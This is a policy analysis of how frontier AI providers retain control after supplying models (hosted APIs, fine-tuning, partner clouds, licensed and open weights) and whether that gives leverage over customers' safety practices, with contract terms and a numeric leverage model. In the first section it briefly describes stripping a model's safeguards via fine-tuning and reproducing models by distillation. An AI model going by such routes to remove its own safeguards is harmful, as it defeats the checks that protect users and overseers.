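# Does supplying frontier AI models give providers leverage over other organisations' safety practices?

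## What providers hand over, and what they can still control

A handful of companies develop the most capable AI models and supply them to other organisations. App developers build products on the models, cloud companies run them for their own customers, testing bodies check them for dangerous abilities, and governments use them for office work and military planning. This raises the questions of whether a company can use its position as supplier to make these organisations more careful, and whether supplying a model means losing control over what people then do with it. Gaining that influence may conflict with keeping control. A customer may value a copy it can run and alter on its own machines more than metered access, but once it has the copy, the company has much less left to withhold.

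The provider is the company that developed the model and decides who may use it and how. A third party is any outside organisation that receives the model, whether an app developer, a cloud host, an evaluator, a rival developer or a government. Most of the dispute concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. A safety practice is something an organisation does to prevent harm from AI, such as testing, monitoring, human review, account security or limits on use. A provider has leverage when it can use a third party's desire for the model to get that party to adopt or keep a safety practice it would otherwise not have.

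A provider hands over either a service or the model's weights, which are a very large set of numbers. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes the weights as the parameters that define a model's behaviour. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model and alter it, usually by fine-tuning, which Microsoft defines as further training on a smaller dataset that adjusts the weights and makes the model more specialised.

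Providers try to limit harm through safeguards and usage policies. A safeguard is a technical measure, either trained into the model or run around it, such as a classifier that screens requests and blocks some of them. A usage policy is the provider's written rules on what customers may use the model for and what they must do. Safeguards work even on customers who have never read the rules, while a usage policy works only if the customer complies or the provider can notice a breach and respond. The last resort is a cut-off, which suspends or ends the customer's access.

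### Five forms of supply

How much control a provider keeps after supplying a model depends on whether it can still see how people use the model, refuse requests, update the model, and cut off a user.

Hosted access preserves all four. The model stays on machines the provider controls, and customers send it requests, usually through a programming interface (API). The customer controls the prompt, the context and any guardrails around the call, but not the weights, the updates or what the provider logs, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). By default, OpenAI keeps logs of most API traffic for up to 30 days to enforce its usage policies. OpenAI also decides when to retire a model. It gives at least six months' notice for generally available models and as little as two weeks for previews, but may move faster for safety or compliance reasons.

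Customers bargain over what the provider may see. OpenAI lets approved customers keep their content out of its monitoring logs, but they then become responsible for making sure that their own users follow OpenAI's policies. OpenAI can no longer easily check whether they meet this responsibility. It reserves the right to withdraw the exemption for particular models and customers, with written notice.

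Anthropic moved towards more monitoring in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 and required prompts and answers to be retained for 30 days on every platform offering the model. Anthropic's *Covered Models* extends the rule to later models of the same tier. The company explained in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that sophisticated misuse can run across many sessions and accounts, so checking each exchange separately misses the pattern. Many customers in regulated industries had difficulty with the rule. In September Anthropic announced a compromise in which customers can keep the logs in a cloud account they control, Anthropic's automated systems scan them, and warnings go to the customer's own staff. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier, The Stack reported. By Anthropic's account, customers gained control of the records while Anthropic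 continued to run the detection, though an announcement full of customer endorsements is a poor guide to how hard the bargaining was.

Hosted fine-tuning lets a customer alter the model without receiving its weights. The customer uploads training data, and the provider trains the model and keeps it on its own machines. This gives the provider two more points at which it can refuse. On its Azure cloud service, Microsoft has screened uploaded data and stopped the job if the data contained harmful content above a set severity, then tested the finished model before the customer could deploy it. A customer could use fine-tuning to remove the model's safeguards. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite an experiment in which researchers did this to a closed model through its fine-tuning API. They argue that the provider can at least detect such an attack and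 revoke access, but this depends on how good the screening is.

OpenAI is phasing out its fine-tuning service. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting jobs from organisations new to fine-tuning, and from 6 January 2027 it will accept no new jobs, even from active customers. Fine-tuned models already in use will run until OpenAI retires their base models. According to a blog post by the software vendor Tessl, which is thin evidence, Google still offers managed fine-tuning of its Gemini models, and Amazon's cloud offers it for Claude.

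When a model runs in a partner's cloud, another company stands between the provider and the user. Amazon Web Services (AWS), for example, sells access to several providers' models through its Bedrock service. AWS says it copies each model into accounts that the provider cannot access, so the provider cannot see the logs or the customers' prompts and answers. AWS, as the host, enforces the usage policies. Under the terms in *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, it may use automated systems to look for breaches of its own policies and the model providers', and may suspend customers who breach them or do not answer its questions. Updates also have to go through the host, because the provider cannot reach the copy that users are running.

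Fable 5 strained this arrangement. InfoQ (2026) reported that, at launch, customers had to let their data leave AWS's boundary to use the model, which no earlier Bedrock model had required. AWS has since dropped that requirement. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS now keeps prompts and answers inside its own boundary for up to 30 days and may review them, and Anthropic receives nothing. Anthropic nonetheless says that its real-time classifiers apply to all traffic for these models. The two accounts are easiest to reconcile if the classifiers run on AWS's side. The provider also keeps some control over exemptions, because AWS and the provider jointly decide which accounts may use such a model with no retention.

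A provider that licenses weights to a single partner gives that partner a copy of the model. Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, imagine a company that gives its weights to a government AI safety institute, API fine-tuning to trusted researchers and a chat window to the public. The company can choose the institute carefully and write strict terms, but it cannot watch what happens on the institute's machines. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, mentions partial remedies, such as licence keys that expire and weights that perform well only with a secret key, but judges them likely to be less secure than keeping the model in the cloud. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, considers restricted downloads an unreliable technical barrier because a recipient can send the weights to others, though the restriction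 still puts some obstacle in the way. Weights can also leak before their planned release, as happened with Stability AI's image model Stable Diffusion 12 days after the company released a hosted version.

With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights. The provider then cannot monitor a copy, limit its use, repair its safeguards or recall it, and users can fine-tune the safeguards away. The provider is left with only the licence. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, yet Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that they were used for Chinese military purposes anyway. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls a usage policy in this position "a document, not a control". Toh and Jain list private deployment, independent auditing and reduced dependence on a small number of providers as benefits of open release. The last of these weakens providers'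 leverage, because dependence gives them something to bargain with.

| Form of supply | See use | Refuse requests | Update the model | Cut the user off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Yes, unless the provider has granted an exemption | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Yes, including the training data | Yes, and it can reject a training job or an altered model | Yes; the altered model ends with its base model | Yes |
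| Partner's cloud (Bedrock) | No; the host can | Through safeguards supplied with the model and the host's own checks | Through the host | Through the host |
| Weights licensed to one partner | Only what the partner reports | Only through safeguards the partner leaves in place | Only if the partner installs the new version | By contract; technically only if a key or similar lock holds |
| Open weights | No | Only through safeguards the user leaves in place | New releases only; old copies remain | No |

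### How the idea developed

In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, while it and outside partners studied the potential for harm. This staged release gave OpenAI time more than control. The smaller versions were weaker at every task, including harmless ones, and OpenAI could not stop recipients from modifying them. A year later OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an API. It approved users, classified proposed uses as generally safe, disallowed or subject to case-by-case review, and held application developers to safety standards. A developer who wanted to build an open-ended chatbot could expect a refusal, while a chatbot that answered only mathematics questions would probably be approved. The first large commercial API therefore already placed conditions on how customers designed their products.

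Shevlane named this approach structured access: a controlled interaction that prevents harmful use and stops the user from getting round the restrictions by modifying or reproducing the model. One way to reproduce a model is distillation, which means training another model on its outputs so that the new model acquires some of the same abilities. Hosting alone does not prevent distillation, but a provider can make it harder by capping the number of queries. Solaiman then set out a gradient of release with six levels, from fully closed through staged, hosted, API and downloadable access to fully open. More open release lets outsiders study a system better but makes its risks harder for the developer to control. However, few people own hardware that can run a large model. *Beyond Release* (2025) argues that outcomes depend on whether people have the resources to use a system as well as on whether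 its developer has made it available.

Kembery and Reed examined how companies choose among forms of access and found the process ad hoc and opaque. They propose Responsible Access Policies, which would require a company to test what a model can do under each form of access, assess the risks posed by each group of users, and commit in advance to conditions for granting or revoking access. They urge particular caution over anything a company cannot take back, especially downloadable weights. Publishing such a policy would also show third parties what conduct would put their access at risk.

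All these schemes concentrate decisions with the provider, which Shevlane treats as a serious objection. He answers that governments or independent bodies could set the terms of access. Toh and Jain go further and would have regulators, not developers, decide who may obtain each tier of capability.

### Which practices are at stake

The safety practices that matter depend on who receives the model. A company running a companion app has to protect minors by checking ages, limiting sexual content and responding when a child is in distress. A cloud host has to secure the model's weights and its customers' accounts. An evaluator tests models for dangerous abilities, sometimes with the safeguards switched off, so it has to contain the model so that it cannot reach real systems. An army needs rules for using the model, above all on which decisions stay with people. For a rival developer, the relevant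 practice is how it tests its own models before release.

A provider can see how its model is used without seeing these practices. With full logs, it might read a child's conversation with an app and still not know whether the developer employs anyone to deal with such conversations. A military customer's logs would show which questions officers put to the model, but not who approved the action that followed. To learn this, a provider needs audits, reports or inspection rights, which it doesn't get by hosting the model.

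### Leverage, safeguards and selection

A provider can make the use of its model safer without having any leverage over its customers. If a classifier blocks a request for help with a cyberattack, the customer's app is safer, but its developer hasn't changed its own practices and might still be careless after switching to another model.

Choosing customers who are already careful can look even more like influence. Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Vetted access means that the provider checks recipients and requires them to accept extra conditions. If those partners turn out to have excellent security, they may have had it before they were vetted. Only the extra conditions could have changed their behaviour. The same problem applies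 to the large banks that helped design Anthropic's September compromise, because Anthropic itself notes that enterprises have long monitored their staff for insider risk.

Evidence of leverage therefore needs a comparison with what the third party does, or would do, without the condition. Bedrock allows an unusually clean comparison. AWS says it reviews customers' content only for models whose provider requires human review "as a condition of access", and that most models on the service have no such requirement. AWS's description leaves open how often or how well anyone reviews the content. Still, providers appear to have changed what AWS does, since the difference in practice within the same host is hard to explain by safeguards or selection.

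The same documentation includes a ready-made setting for organisations that cannot permit human review, which blocks every model that requires it. A customer who applies this setting loses Fable 5 and has to use the best alternative available. On Bedrock that might be Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8, which permits zero retention. How much a provider can ask for depends heavily on how good that alternative is.

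## When dependence on a model becomes influence: the theory

A customer that dislikes a provider's safety condition can comply with it, agree to it but ignore it, or switch to another model. A simple calculation gives an upper limit on what the provider can ask. Its numbers are hypothetical.

Suppose the practice costs the customer *c* a year. Let *p* be the chance that the provider finds a breach and responds by ending access, and let *L* be what the customer then loses. A customer that weighs only money keeps the practice if

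*c* < *p* × *L*

An app developer might earn 100 a year with the provider's model. The best substitute would earn it 95, and switching would cost 3, so losing access would cost it 8. If it keeps the practice, it earns 100 minus *c*. If it drops the practice and *p* is 0.5, it has an even chance of earning 100 or 92, an average of 96. So it keeps the practice as long as *c* is below 4.

Cost here means net cost. Some practices pay for themselves, for example by preventing lawsuits, and the developer would adopt those anyway. Leverage applies only to practices whose net cost to the developer is above zero but below the limit.

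| Situation | Loss if access ends (*L*) | Chance that the provider finds a breach and acts (*p*) | Limit on the practice's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access; the substitute earns 95 | 8 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Hosted access; the substitute earns 100 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| The third party already holds the weights | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Before access begins; the provider can check the measure in advance | 5 | 1 | 5 |

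When the substitute is just as good, the developer's only reason to stay is the cost of switching. Once the developer has the weights, the provider can withhold only upgrades, worth 2 in this example, and it rarely learns of a breach. Before access begins, the developer has built nothing around the model, so it has no switching costs and would lose only 5 (100 minus 95) if refused access. But the provider can refuse to supply the model until it has seen the measure in place, so the developer can't get away with a breach.

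A provider that plans to hand over weights therefore has most of its influence before the transfer. It could ask for secure servers and inspect them before sending the weights. A promise to keep reviewing risky conversations for years afterwards is worth much less, because the recipient has a financial reason to keep the promise only if doing so costs less than 0.2.

The more a provider charges for its model, the less it can demand in safety conditions, because both reduce what the customer gains from using the model. If the provider raises its fee by 2, the developer earns 98 with the model, its loss from a cut-off falls to 6, and the limit falls from 4 to 3. A provider that charges customers the full value of having a better model has nothing left to offer in exchange for safety conditions.

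The length of the provider's lead also matters. If the substitute stayed behind for three years, the developer would lose 18 instead of 8 by losing access. If it caught up within months, the loss would be little more than the cost of switching. Leverage therefore depends partly on how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones, which researchers have tried to measure.

The formula also leaves out the risk that a provider cuts off a compliant customer, whether by mistake, for commercial reasons or on a government's orders. If the chance of that is *q*, complying removes only part of the risk, and the condition becomes *c* < (*p* − *q*) × *L*. With *q* at 0.2, the developer's limit drops from 4 to 2.4. Unpredictable cutoffs therefore weaken the provider's influence, even when customers fear them.

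### Would the provider carry out the threat?

The chance *p* is the chance that the provider finds a breach multiplied by the chance that it acts on a breach it has found. If the provider would find 80% of breaches but act on only a quarter of those, *p* is 0.2 and the developer will accept costs of up to 1.6. Even finding breaches is hard, because usage logs reveal little about a customer's own practices.

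A provider's threat to cut off a customer is credible only if the provider would gain more than it lost by carrying it out. It would lose that customer's fees and might alarm other customers. But the cut-off may also prevent harm, reduce the provider's legal exposure and persuade other customers that it enforces its rules. Suppose the provider would lose 6 units of profit, but 40 other customers would keep up safety practices worth 0.2 units each to the provider. The gain is 8 units, so the threat is credible. It is not credible against a customer that brings in 60 units of profit, unless that customer's breach is dangerous or embarrassing enough to make up the difference. Providers may therefore have least influence over their largest customers, whose failures can affect the most people.

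A provider may be more likely to impose a smaller penalty, such as restricting some uses or delaying access to its next model, because this costs it less than losing the customer. A penalty half as large deters equally well if the provider is twice as likely to impose it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) proposes similar graduated penalties for AI chips under an international regime. Hardware that missed a compliance check would lose some capability but keep running, while repeated breaches would lead to suspension and then involve an enforcement body.

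### Hold-up and chokepoints

Before the developer builds its product, the provider can demand at most 5. Afterwards, the developer stands to lose 8. The extra 3 comes from the developer's investment in building around this model. Economists call this the hold-up problem, in which one side makes an investment that is worth less outside the relationship and the other side uses that to renegotiate the terms.

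A customer that foresees this will protect itself. It can design its product so that a switch costs 1 instead of 3, which lowers the limit from 4 to 3. It can also negotiate a fixed term or a long notice period, which gives it time to move before access ends. These are sensible business precautions, and all of them reduce the provider's influence over safety.

The provider also faces hold-up when it hands over weights, because the recipient then has the model and can break any promise that falls due later. The provider can reduce this risk by releasing each new version only if the recipient has kept its earlier promises. This works as long as the recipient wants the next version enough to keep its promises.

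International relations scholars study a related kind of pressure between states. In *Weaponized interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) examine global networks in which most connections run through a few central points. A state that controls those points can use them to gather information or to deny its adversaries access, and the paper's term for the latter is the "chokepoint effect". Its case studies are the internet and SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments. Farrell and Newman argue that to use this power, a state needs effective jurisdiction over the central points, as well as domestic institutions and norms suited to exploiting them.

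The theory is about states, but Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the condition more broadly, to include any "actor" whose place in a network gives it a bargaining advantage over others in "a contained system". A company that hosts a frontier model has both tools, since it can read its logs and end access.

The comparison is limited because a bank needs SWIFT to reach other banks that use it, whereas an app developer gains little from using the same model as its competitors and can leave more easily. A market with good open-weight models is also hardly a contained system. Jurisdiction matters in a different way too, because the government that regulates a provider may be able to decide whom the provider serves, in which case some of the provider's leverage belongs to the government.

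Farrell and Newman raise the possibility that states overuse these tools, and ask how targets respond. An AI provider has the same problem on a smaller scale. Cutting off one customer makes the provider's next threat more believable, but it also gives every other customer a reason to keep a second supplier ready.

### Influence and added harm

Supplying a model can be a mistake even when it gives the provider effective leverage, because the model may enable more harm than the provider's conditions prevent. The outcome should be compared with what would happen if the third party used its substitute without conditions.

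Suppose the developer would cause 10 units of expected harm a year with the substitute, measured separately from money. The provider's stronger model would raise this to 13, because users can do more with it. If the provider secures practices that prevent 4 units, the total falls to 9, and supplying the model has reduced harm. If the developer accepts only cheap measures that prevent 2, the total is 11, and leaving the developer with the substitute would have been safer. The comparison should also include the effect of safeguards that run on the provider's own machines, although these involve no leverage.

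A provider's leverage and the harm it adds by supplying a model often both come from the model's advantage over substitutes. Supplying a model that is only slightly better than the substitute adds little danger but gives the provider little influence. If there is no substitute, the provider can demand a great deal, but all the harm that follows depends on its decision to supply. The case for supplying looks strongest where the model's advantage is commercially valuable without being especially dangerous. Better customer service might be an example, while better skill at finding software vulnerabilities is a much harder case.

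When a provider hands over a model's weights, its influence over the recipient shrinks to almost nothing over time, while the recipient and anyone else who obtains a copy keep the capability.

### The dispute over supply

The argument that supplying models brings influence usually starts with free riding. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) observe that states may all gain from common safety standards while each has a reason to ignore them. Countries with less advanced AI sectors may refuse to join an agreement if they think it would hold back their own industries. Making access to AI's benefits conditional on reducing risk would give these countries something to lose. The same reasoning applies to a start-up that skimps on safety because its competitors do. Appeals to responsibility don't change its costs, but it might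 spend more on safety if it could otherwise lose access to the model it depends on.

Dennis and colleagues also report the opposing worry about losing control, citing *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) by Seger and colleagues. A provider that withholds a model can still release it later, but releasing the weights is irreversible. Dennis and colleagues also relay the concern that if sharing brings more developers to the frontier, all of them may feel pressure to cut safety testing and release sooner.

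The irreversibility argument applies mainly to weights, but the competition argument also applies to hosted access if the recipient uses the model to build a rival.

Some ways to promote safety don't depend on supplying models to anyone. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* suggests prizes of millions or billions of dollars for safety breakthroughs, and agreements between frontier developers to commit a share of their profits or research hours to safety. These would support research that others could use, but they wouldn't make a particular app developer check its users' ages.

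Gomes is more concerned about what people do when they can't get access. He argues that severely restricting access without offering a governed alternative pushes demand towards informal use, foreign cloud services and providers outside Western regulation, where oversight is weaker. His evidence is indirect. The US Department of Justice broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The research firm Gartner surveyed 302 cybersecurity leaders and found that 69% of organisations suspected, or had evidence, that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. People do evade export controls and workplace bans, but neither figure measures whether customers leave a provider because it asks for audits or age checks.

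The calculation supports a narrower version of the argument. If the provider checks poorly, a customer has no reason to leave, because it can keep the model while complying only on paper. If the provider checks well, it leaves when the practice costs more than the customer would lose by switching, which is 8 for the established developer and 5 for a new one. Gomes similarly warns that heavy compliance costs under chip rules could push users towards ungoverned alternatives.

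Gomes accepts that restricting access doesn't always backfire and can reduce real risks, especially those from extreme capabilities. He expects that monitored cloud services with subsidised access would keep more activity where auditors can see it. A provider of hosted models could offer a similar service. Gomes prefers open weights running on chips with built-in checks, but the displacement argument applies at least as well to conditional supply.

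Another objection is that, even if leverage works perfectly, a private company would be deciding how thousands of other organisations behave, with little say from them in the rules. Dennis and colleagues warn that frontier AI companies and governments have significant power to set the terms of sharing, and that relying on them could reinforce existing imbalances. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, also discuss the sharing of AI's benefits in the context of existing inequalities between states.

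Dependence can also turn a fair arrangement into a coercive one. Dennis and colleagues imagine a country that relies on a foreign model for its public services, until the state behind the model threatens to revoke access unless the country adopts certain policies. The problem remains even when the arrangement has a genuine safety purpose. They point to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limited the spread of weapons but left lasting inequalities between nuclear and non-nuclear powers.

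Their example involves states, but a company could do much the same to a customer. The same calculation applies to conditions unrelated to safety, so a threat that makes a developer check ages could equally make it abandon a competing product. Dennis and colleagues worry about conditions such as bans on developing rival models and requirements to use only the provider's cloud.

Gomes argues that no single government, vendor or regulator should control enforcement of his chip scheme. He wants several parties to approve serious sanctions, with audit logs, expiry dates for the rules and formal seats for civil society groups. Such checks would slow a provider down, but they need not weaken its influence, because they would also protect compliant customers. Suppose independent review lowered the chance of punishing a breach from 0.5 to 0.45, and the chance of wrongly cutting off a compliant customer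 from 0.2 to 0.05. The developer's limit would then rise from 2.4 to 3.2.

### Trading access for safety commitments

Most proposals for a formal trade involve states. One precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and gained access to peaceful nuclear technology, subject to inspection. Gomes also describes a smaller American scheme, established in 2007, that lets approved foreign buyers receive certain sensitive goods without individual export licences. The buyers must accept monitoring and limits on use.

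*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests that distributing resources and technologies could encourage states behind the frontier to join an agreement. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Ho and colleagues, proposes an international research project that would publish its safety findings but reserve its commercially valuable innovations for member states, which would collectively own them or license them cheaply. This division seems right, because withholding a safety method to gain leverage would leave non-members more dangerous.

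A recipient has to believe that the benefits will arrive. Dennis and colleagues expect recipients to be sceptical, because rich countries have often broken their promises on foreign aid. Only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's aid target in 2023. A state that gives up its own AI programme in exchange for access, and then loses that access, is worse off than if it had never agreed.

The kind of benefit that leading states share also affects competition. If a lagging state can count on a share of the benefits, it has less reason to take risks to win. But Dennis and colleagues cite models by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe in which sharing can have the opposite effect, because shared technology may bring a lagging state close enough to the leader to join a race it would otherwise have avoided. By this logic, access to finished applications is safer to trade than training methods or weights.

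In *Nearcast based deployment problem analysis*, Holden Karnofsky imagines a company called Magma that expects to build transformative AI within a year and is six months to two years ahead of its rivals. Magma widely shares information that reduces risk, gives more sensitive information only to cautious developers, and makes deals with rivals that might include mergers or equity stakes. An international agency monitors AI projects and endorses those that behave well, and suppliers of computing power could favour the endorsed projects. Karnofsky also suggests making some of Magma's products available only to states that comply with a wider regulatory regime.

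The scenario assumes that Magma and the agency both mean well and that Magma is clearly ahead. Both assumptions favour the strategy. A rival developer can use its own model instead of Magma's, so when the two models are close in capability, it loses little by refusing Magma's terms.

Providers can increase one another's leverage by setting the same conditions. In the example so far, the developer can avoid the practice by switching to the substitute. Suppose instead that the substitute's provider demands the same practice and enforces it fully. A developer that loses access then has to pay for the practice anyway, so its loss rises from 8 to 8 + *c*. With *p* still at 0.5, the limit doubles from 4 to 8.

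Open-weight models reduce the gain from the agreement but do not eliminate it. If an open-weight model that comes without conditions would earn the developer 90, before the same switching cost of 3, the developer would lose at most 13 by switching to it. The limit then cannot rise above 6.5.

Each provider also has an incentive to break the agreement. Suppose both providers require a practice that costs customers 6, and check that it is in place before granting access. The stronger model is worth 94 to a new customer and the weaker one 89. If the weaker provider drops the requirement, its model is worth 95 and it wins the customer. Competition law may also stop providers from agreeing on terms. A law that bound every provider would remove the incentive to undercut, but it could not recall model weights already in circulation.

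## Contracts, licences and laws: what third parties are required to do

Providers' terms are mostly bans. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid customers to use their models for malicious hacking, weapons development or fraud, and a customer that never planned to do these things can comply without changing its practices. Providers' leverage could lead to safer practice through a smaller group of terms that require customers to do something, such as having a person check the model's answers.

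### Duties in the usage policies

OpenAI writes most of the duties it places on customers as exceptions to bans. Its *Usage policies* (2026), effective from 20 November, prohibit customers from automating high-stakes actions without human review in sensitive areas, including medicine, employment, housing, credit and migration. A recruitment company can therefore keep the model out of hiring decisions or have a person review them. OpenAI doesn't specify who should do the review or how thorough it must be. It also requires customers to involve a licensed professional when their products give tailored advice of a kind that needs a licence.

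Anthropic's more detailed *Usage Policy* requires a qualified person to review high-risk recommendations before they reach the individual or take effect. The reviewer must have the training or experience to judge the output and the authority to change it. If a lender uses Claude to recommend refusing a loan, someone who understands lending must review the recommendation, and the lender must tell the applicant that it used AI. Some wholly favourable decisions, such as paying an insurance claim in full, need no review, but a reduced payment does. This version takes effect on 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a record of the document kept by the tracker ConductAtlas.

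Anthropic's rules for machinery extend to the customer's engineering. When Claude controls equipment that could injure someone, a qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must also enforce its own limits on things like speed and force, regardless of the model's commands. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) are looser about AI agents that act on a customer's behalf. They require oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which leaves most of the judgement to the customer.

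Anthropic has narrowed and then widened the scope of its human-review requirement. *Updating our Usage Policy* introduced extra safety measures for uses that affect matters such as healthcare decisions and legal guidance. In 2025, *Usage Policy Update* limited the requirements to outputs that reach consumers and exempted dealings between businesses. The current policy applies to anyone who uses Claude for a high-risk recommendation, which appears to include an employer that ranks job applicants with an in-house tool.

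Customers had little say in these changes. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* let the company update the terms on 30 days' notice and let customers leave at any time. A developer that has built its product around Claude must then accept the new duty or pay to switch, which is an example of the hold-up problem.

Both companies are less strict about products for children than one might expect. Anthropic lists age verification, content filtering, monitoring and educational material as measures that organisations serving minors might adopt. Its usage policy requires these organisations to follow the guidance, but the guidance is mostly worded as what they "should" do and lets them choose the measures. The only firm requirements from the start are to disclose that the product is an AI and to obey child-protection law. If a product has a high rate of violations and lacks the recommended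 safeguards, Anthropic may ask the organisation to add them, and the organisation may lose its account if it refuses.

OpenAI's *Under 18 API Guidance* recommends additional safeguards without prescribing a full set. It also tells developers to set up zero data retention before processing the personal data of children under 13. This protects the children's privacy but leaves OpenAI with fewer records of how developers' apps treated them.

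### Approval before access

OpenAI used to check many more products before they launched. Its changelog shows that developers had to submit their applications for review until October 2022, when OpenAI stopped making them wait for approval. The next month it stopped requiring them to register applications and relied on monitoring for violations instead. This made the API easier to use, but OpenAI gave up the chance to check safety practices before granting access.

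Customers still need OpenAI's prior approval for national security, intelligence and law enforcement uses, and for services that let third parties use its models directly. They don't need it for an ordinary app that uses an OpenAI model. OpenAI may also exempt a particular partner from a ban after considering the partner's safeguards and commitments to comply, which comes close to a direct exchange of access for safety practices. Anthropic's verification programmes for cybersecurity and life sciences work in a similar way.

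Anthropic may write different restrictions into contracts with governments if it judges the safeguards adequate, although the Pentagon has demanded "any lawful use". OpenAI's *We're updating our Usage Policies* confirms that existing agreements continue to apply, including any express permissions in them. The published policy is therefore a default, and a large customer may have negotiated stricter or looser terms.

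### What a provider can check

A provider that keeps logs has a reasonable chance of finding breaches of a ban on harmful content, because they appear in the prompts and answers. Logs don't show whether a customer has met a requirement for human review. If a customer uses the model to screen job applicants, the log of a thousand rejections looks the same whether a recruiter read every recommendation or none of them.

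A provider can check some requirements without logs. Its staff could open an account on a companion app and see whether the app checks users' ages and tells them they are talking to an AI. This takes little effort, though staff would have to repeat it as the app changes.

| Requirement | What the provider can find out alone | What it needs from the customer |
|---|---|---|
| No malware or weapons development | Much of it, from prompts and answers | The purpose of ambiguous requests |
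| Tell users that they are talking to an AI | Usually, by trying the product | Access, if the product is private |
| Age checks and filters for minors | Partly, by trying the product | Records of failures and complaints |
| Qualified human review | Very little | Reviewers' qualifications, time spent and decisions changed |
| Stop controls on machinery | Very little | Tests or an inspection |
| No training of substitute models | Suspicious patterns of queries | Training records |
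| Prior approval of a use | Whether the customer applied | Evidence that the actual use matches the application |

Even within one account, the chance of detection could be high for a banned request and close to zero for a neglected review.

### Audits, suspensions and liability

A right to audit could close some of this gap. Anthropic says it will "periodically audit" organisations serving minors. Its commercial terms require all customers to cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify how they use the service. Anthropic could use this right to ask a lender to say who reviews its loan decisions. This right is weaker than a right to enter the lender's offices or inspect its records, because Anthropic depends on what the lender chooses to send.

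The clause on audit reports in OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 places the obligation on OpenAI rather than its customers. OpenAI promises to give customers independent auditors' reports on its own security, up to once a year. This is normal for a cloud supplier, whose customers worry about their data. It also shows how much these contracts differ from the arrangements a buyer might use to police a factory in its supply chain.

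Both providers have much stronger rights to suspend customers. Anthropic can suspend a customer if it reasonably believes that the customer or one of the customer's users has broken the usage policy, and it accepts no liability for the resulting losses. Anthropic can also end the contract without giving a reason, with 30 days' notice. OpenAI can suspend a customer for violating its policies, but if an individual user is at fault, it may first ask the customer to close that person's account. This smaller penalty lets OpenAI act without losing the customer.

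Anthropic may suspend a customer for reasons unrelated to safety, either because serving that customer would materially increase costs or because a supplier cuts off something Anthropic needs. A customer that has followed every rule could therefore still lose access.

The contracts also make some breaches expensive even if Anthropic doesn't cut off the customer's access. If a lender skips the required review and a rejected applicant sues Anthropic, the lender must pay for Anthropic's defense and any damages the court awards. The usual cap on liability, equal to the last 12 months' fees, doesn't apply to this duty. The threat depends on someone suing Anthropic and on the lender being able to pay.

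OpenAI also gives customers an incentive to use its safety features. It promises to cover them against certain claims that the model's output infringes someone's intellectual property, but under its service terms a customer loses that cover if it disabled or ignored relevant filters, citations or safety features. The incentive applies only to these claims, so it encourages a publisher to keep a copyright filter on but gives a companion app little extra reason to check users' ages.

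### Licences for model weights

Once someone has downloaded the weights, the provider has to rely on the licence. Meta's licence for Llama 4, released in 2025, lets most people use, alter and redistribute the model. Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 was released need separate permission from Meta. Anyone who redistributes the model must include the licence and display "Built with Llama".

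Meta's licence incorporates a usage policy that resembles those for hosted models. The policy bans military use and the unlicensed practice of professions, among other things. It also requires licensees to disclose the known dangers of their AI systems to the people who use them. Meta can terminate the licence after a breach, and the licensee must then delete the model. But Meta has no log that would show the breach and no way to confirm the deletion.

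OpenRAIL licences are open licences that prohibit certain harmful uses of a model, and they are meant to bind later recipients too. Stability AI used one for Stable Diffusion in 2022. Anyone who passes on the model, or an altered version of it, must include the same restrictions in their agreement with the next recipient. The restrictions include a ban on fully automated decisions that harm a person's legal rights, which effectively requires human involvement in those decisions.

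The Stable Diffusion licence also requires users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version, and it reserves the provider's right to restrict misuse remotely. The provider cannot exercise that right over a copy running on a disconnected computer. The duty to pass on restrictions is equally weak, because if one recipient removes the licence, everyone who later receives the model through them is unaware of it. How often this happens is an empirical question.

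Permissive licences impose almost no conditions. The MIT licence requires users to keep the copyright and permission notice, and Apache 2.0 adds conditions such as marking changed files. Neither lists forbidden uses or requires testing, monitoring or review. DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence in January 2025, and OpenAI released its gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0 later that year. OpenAI thus attached far fewer conditions to models it could no longer control than to those it still hosts. This gave up little practical leverage, but it makes these models attractive substitutes for customers who dislike conditions.

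### Microsoft and G42

A supplier can demand far more in a negotiated contract than in a standard licence. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI and cloud company in Abu Dhabi, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined its board. G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Microsoft's cloud. American officials had worried about G42's links to China and feared that advanced technology might reach Chinese companies through it.

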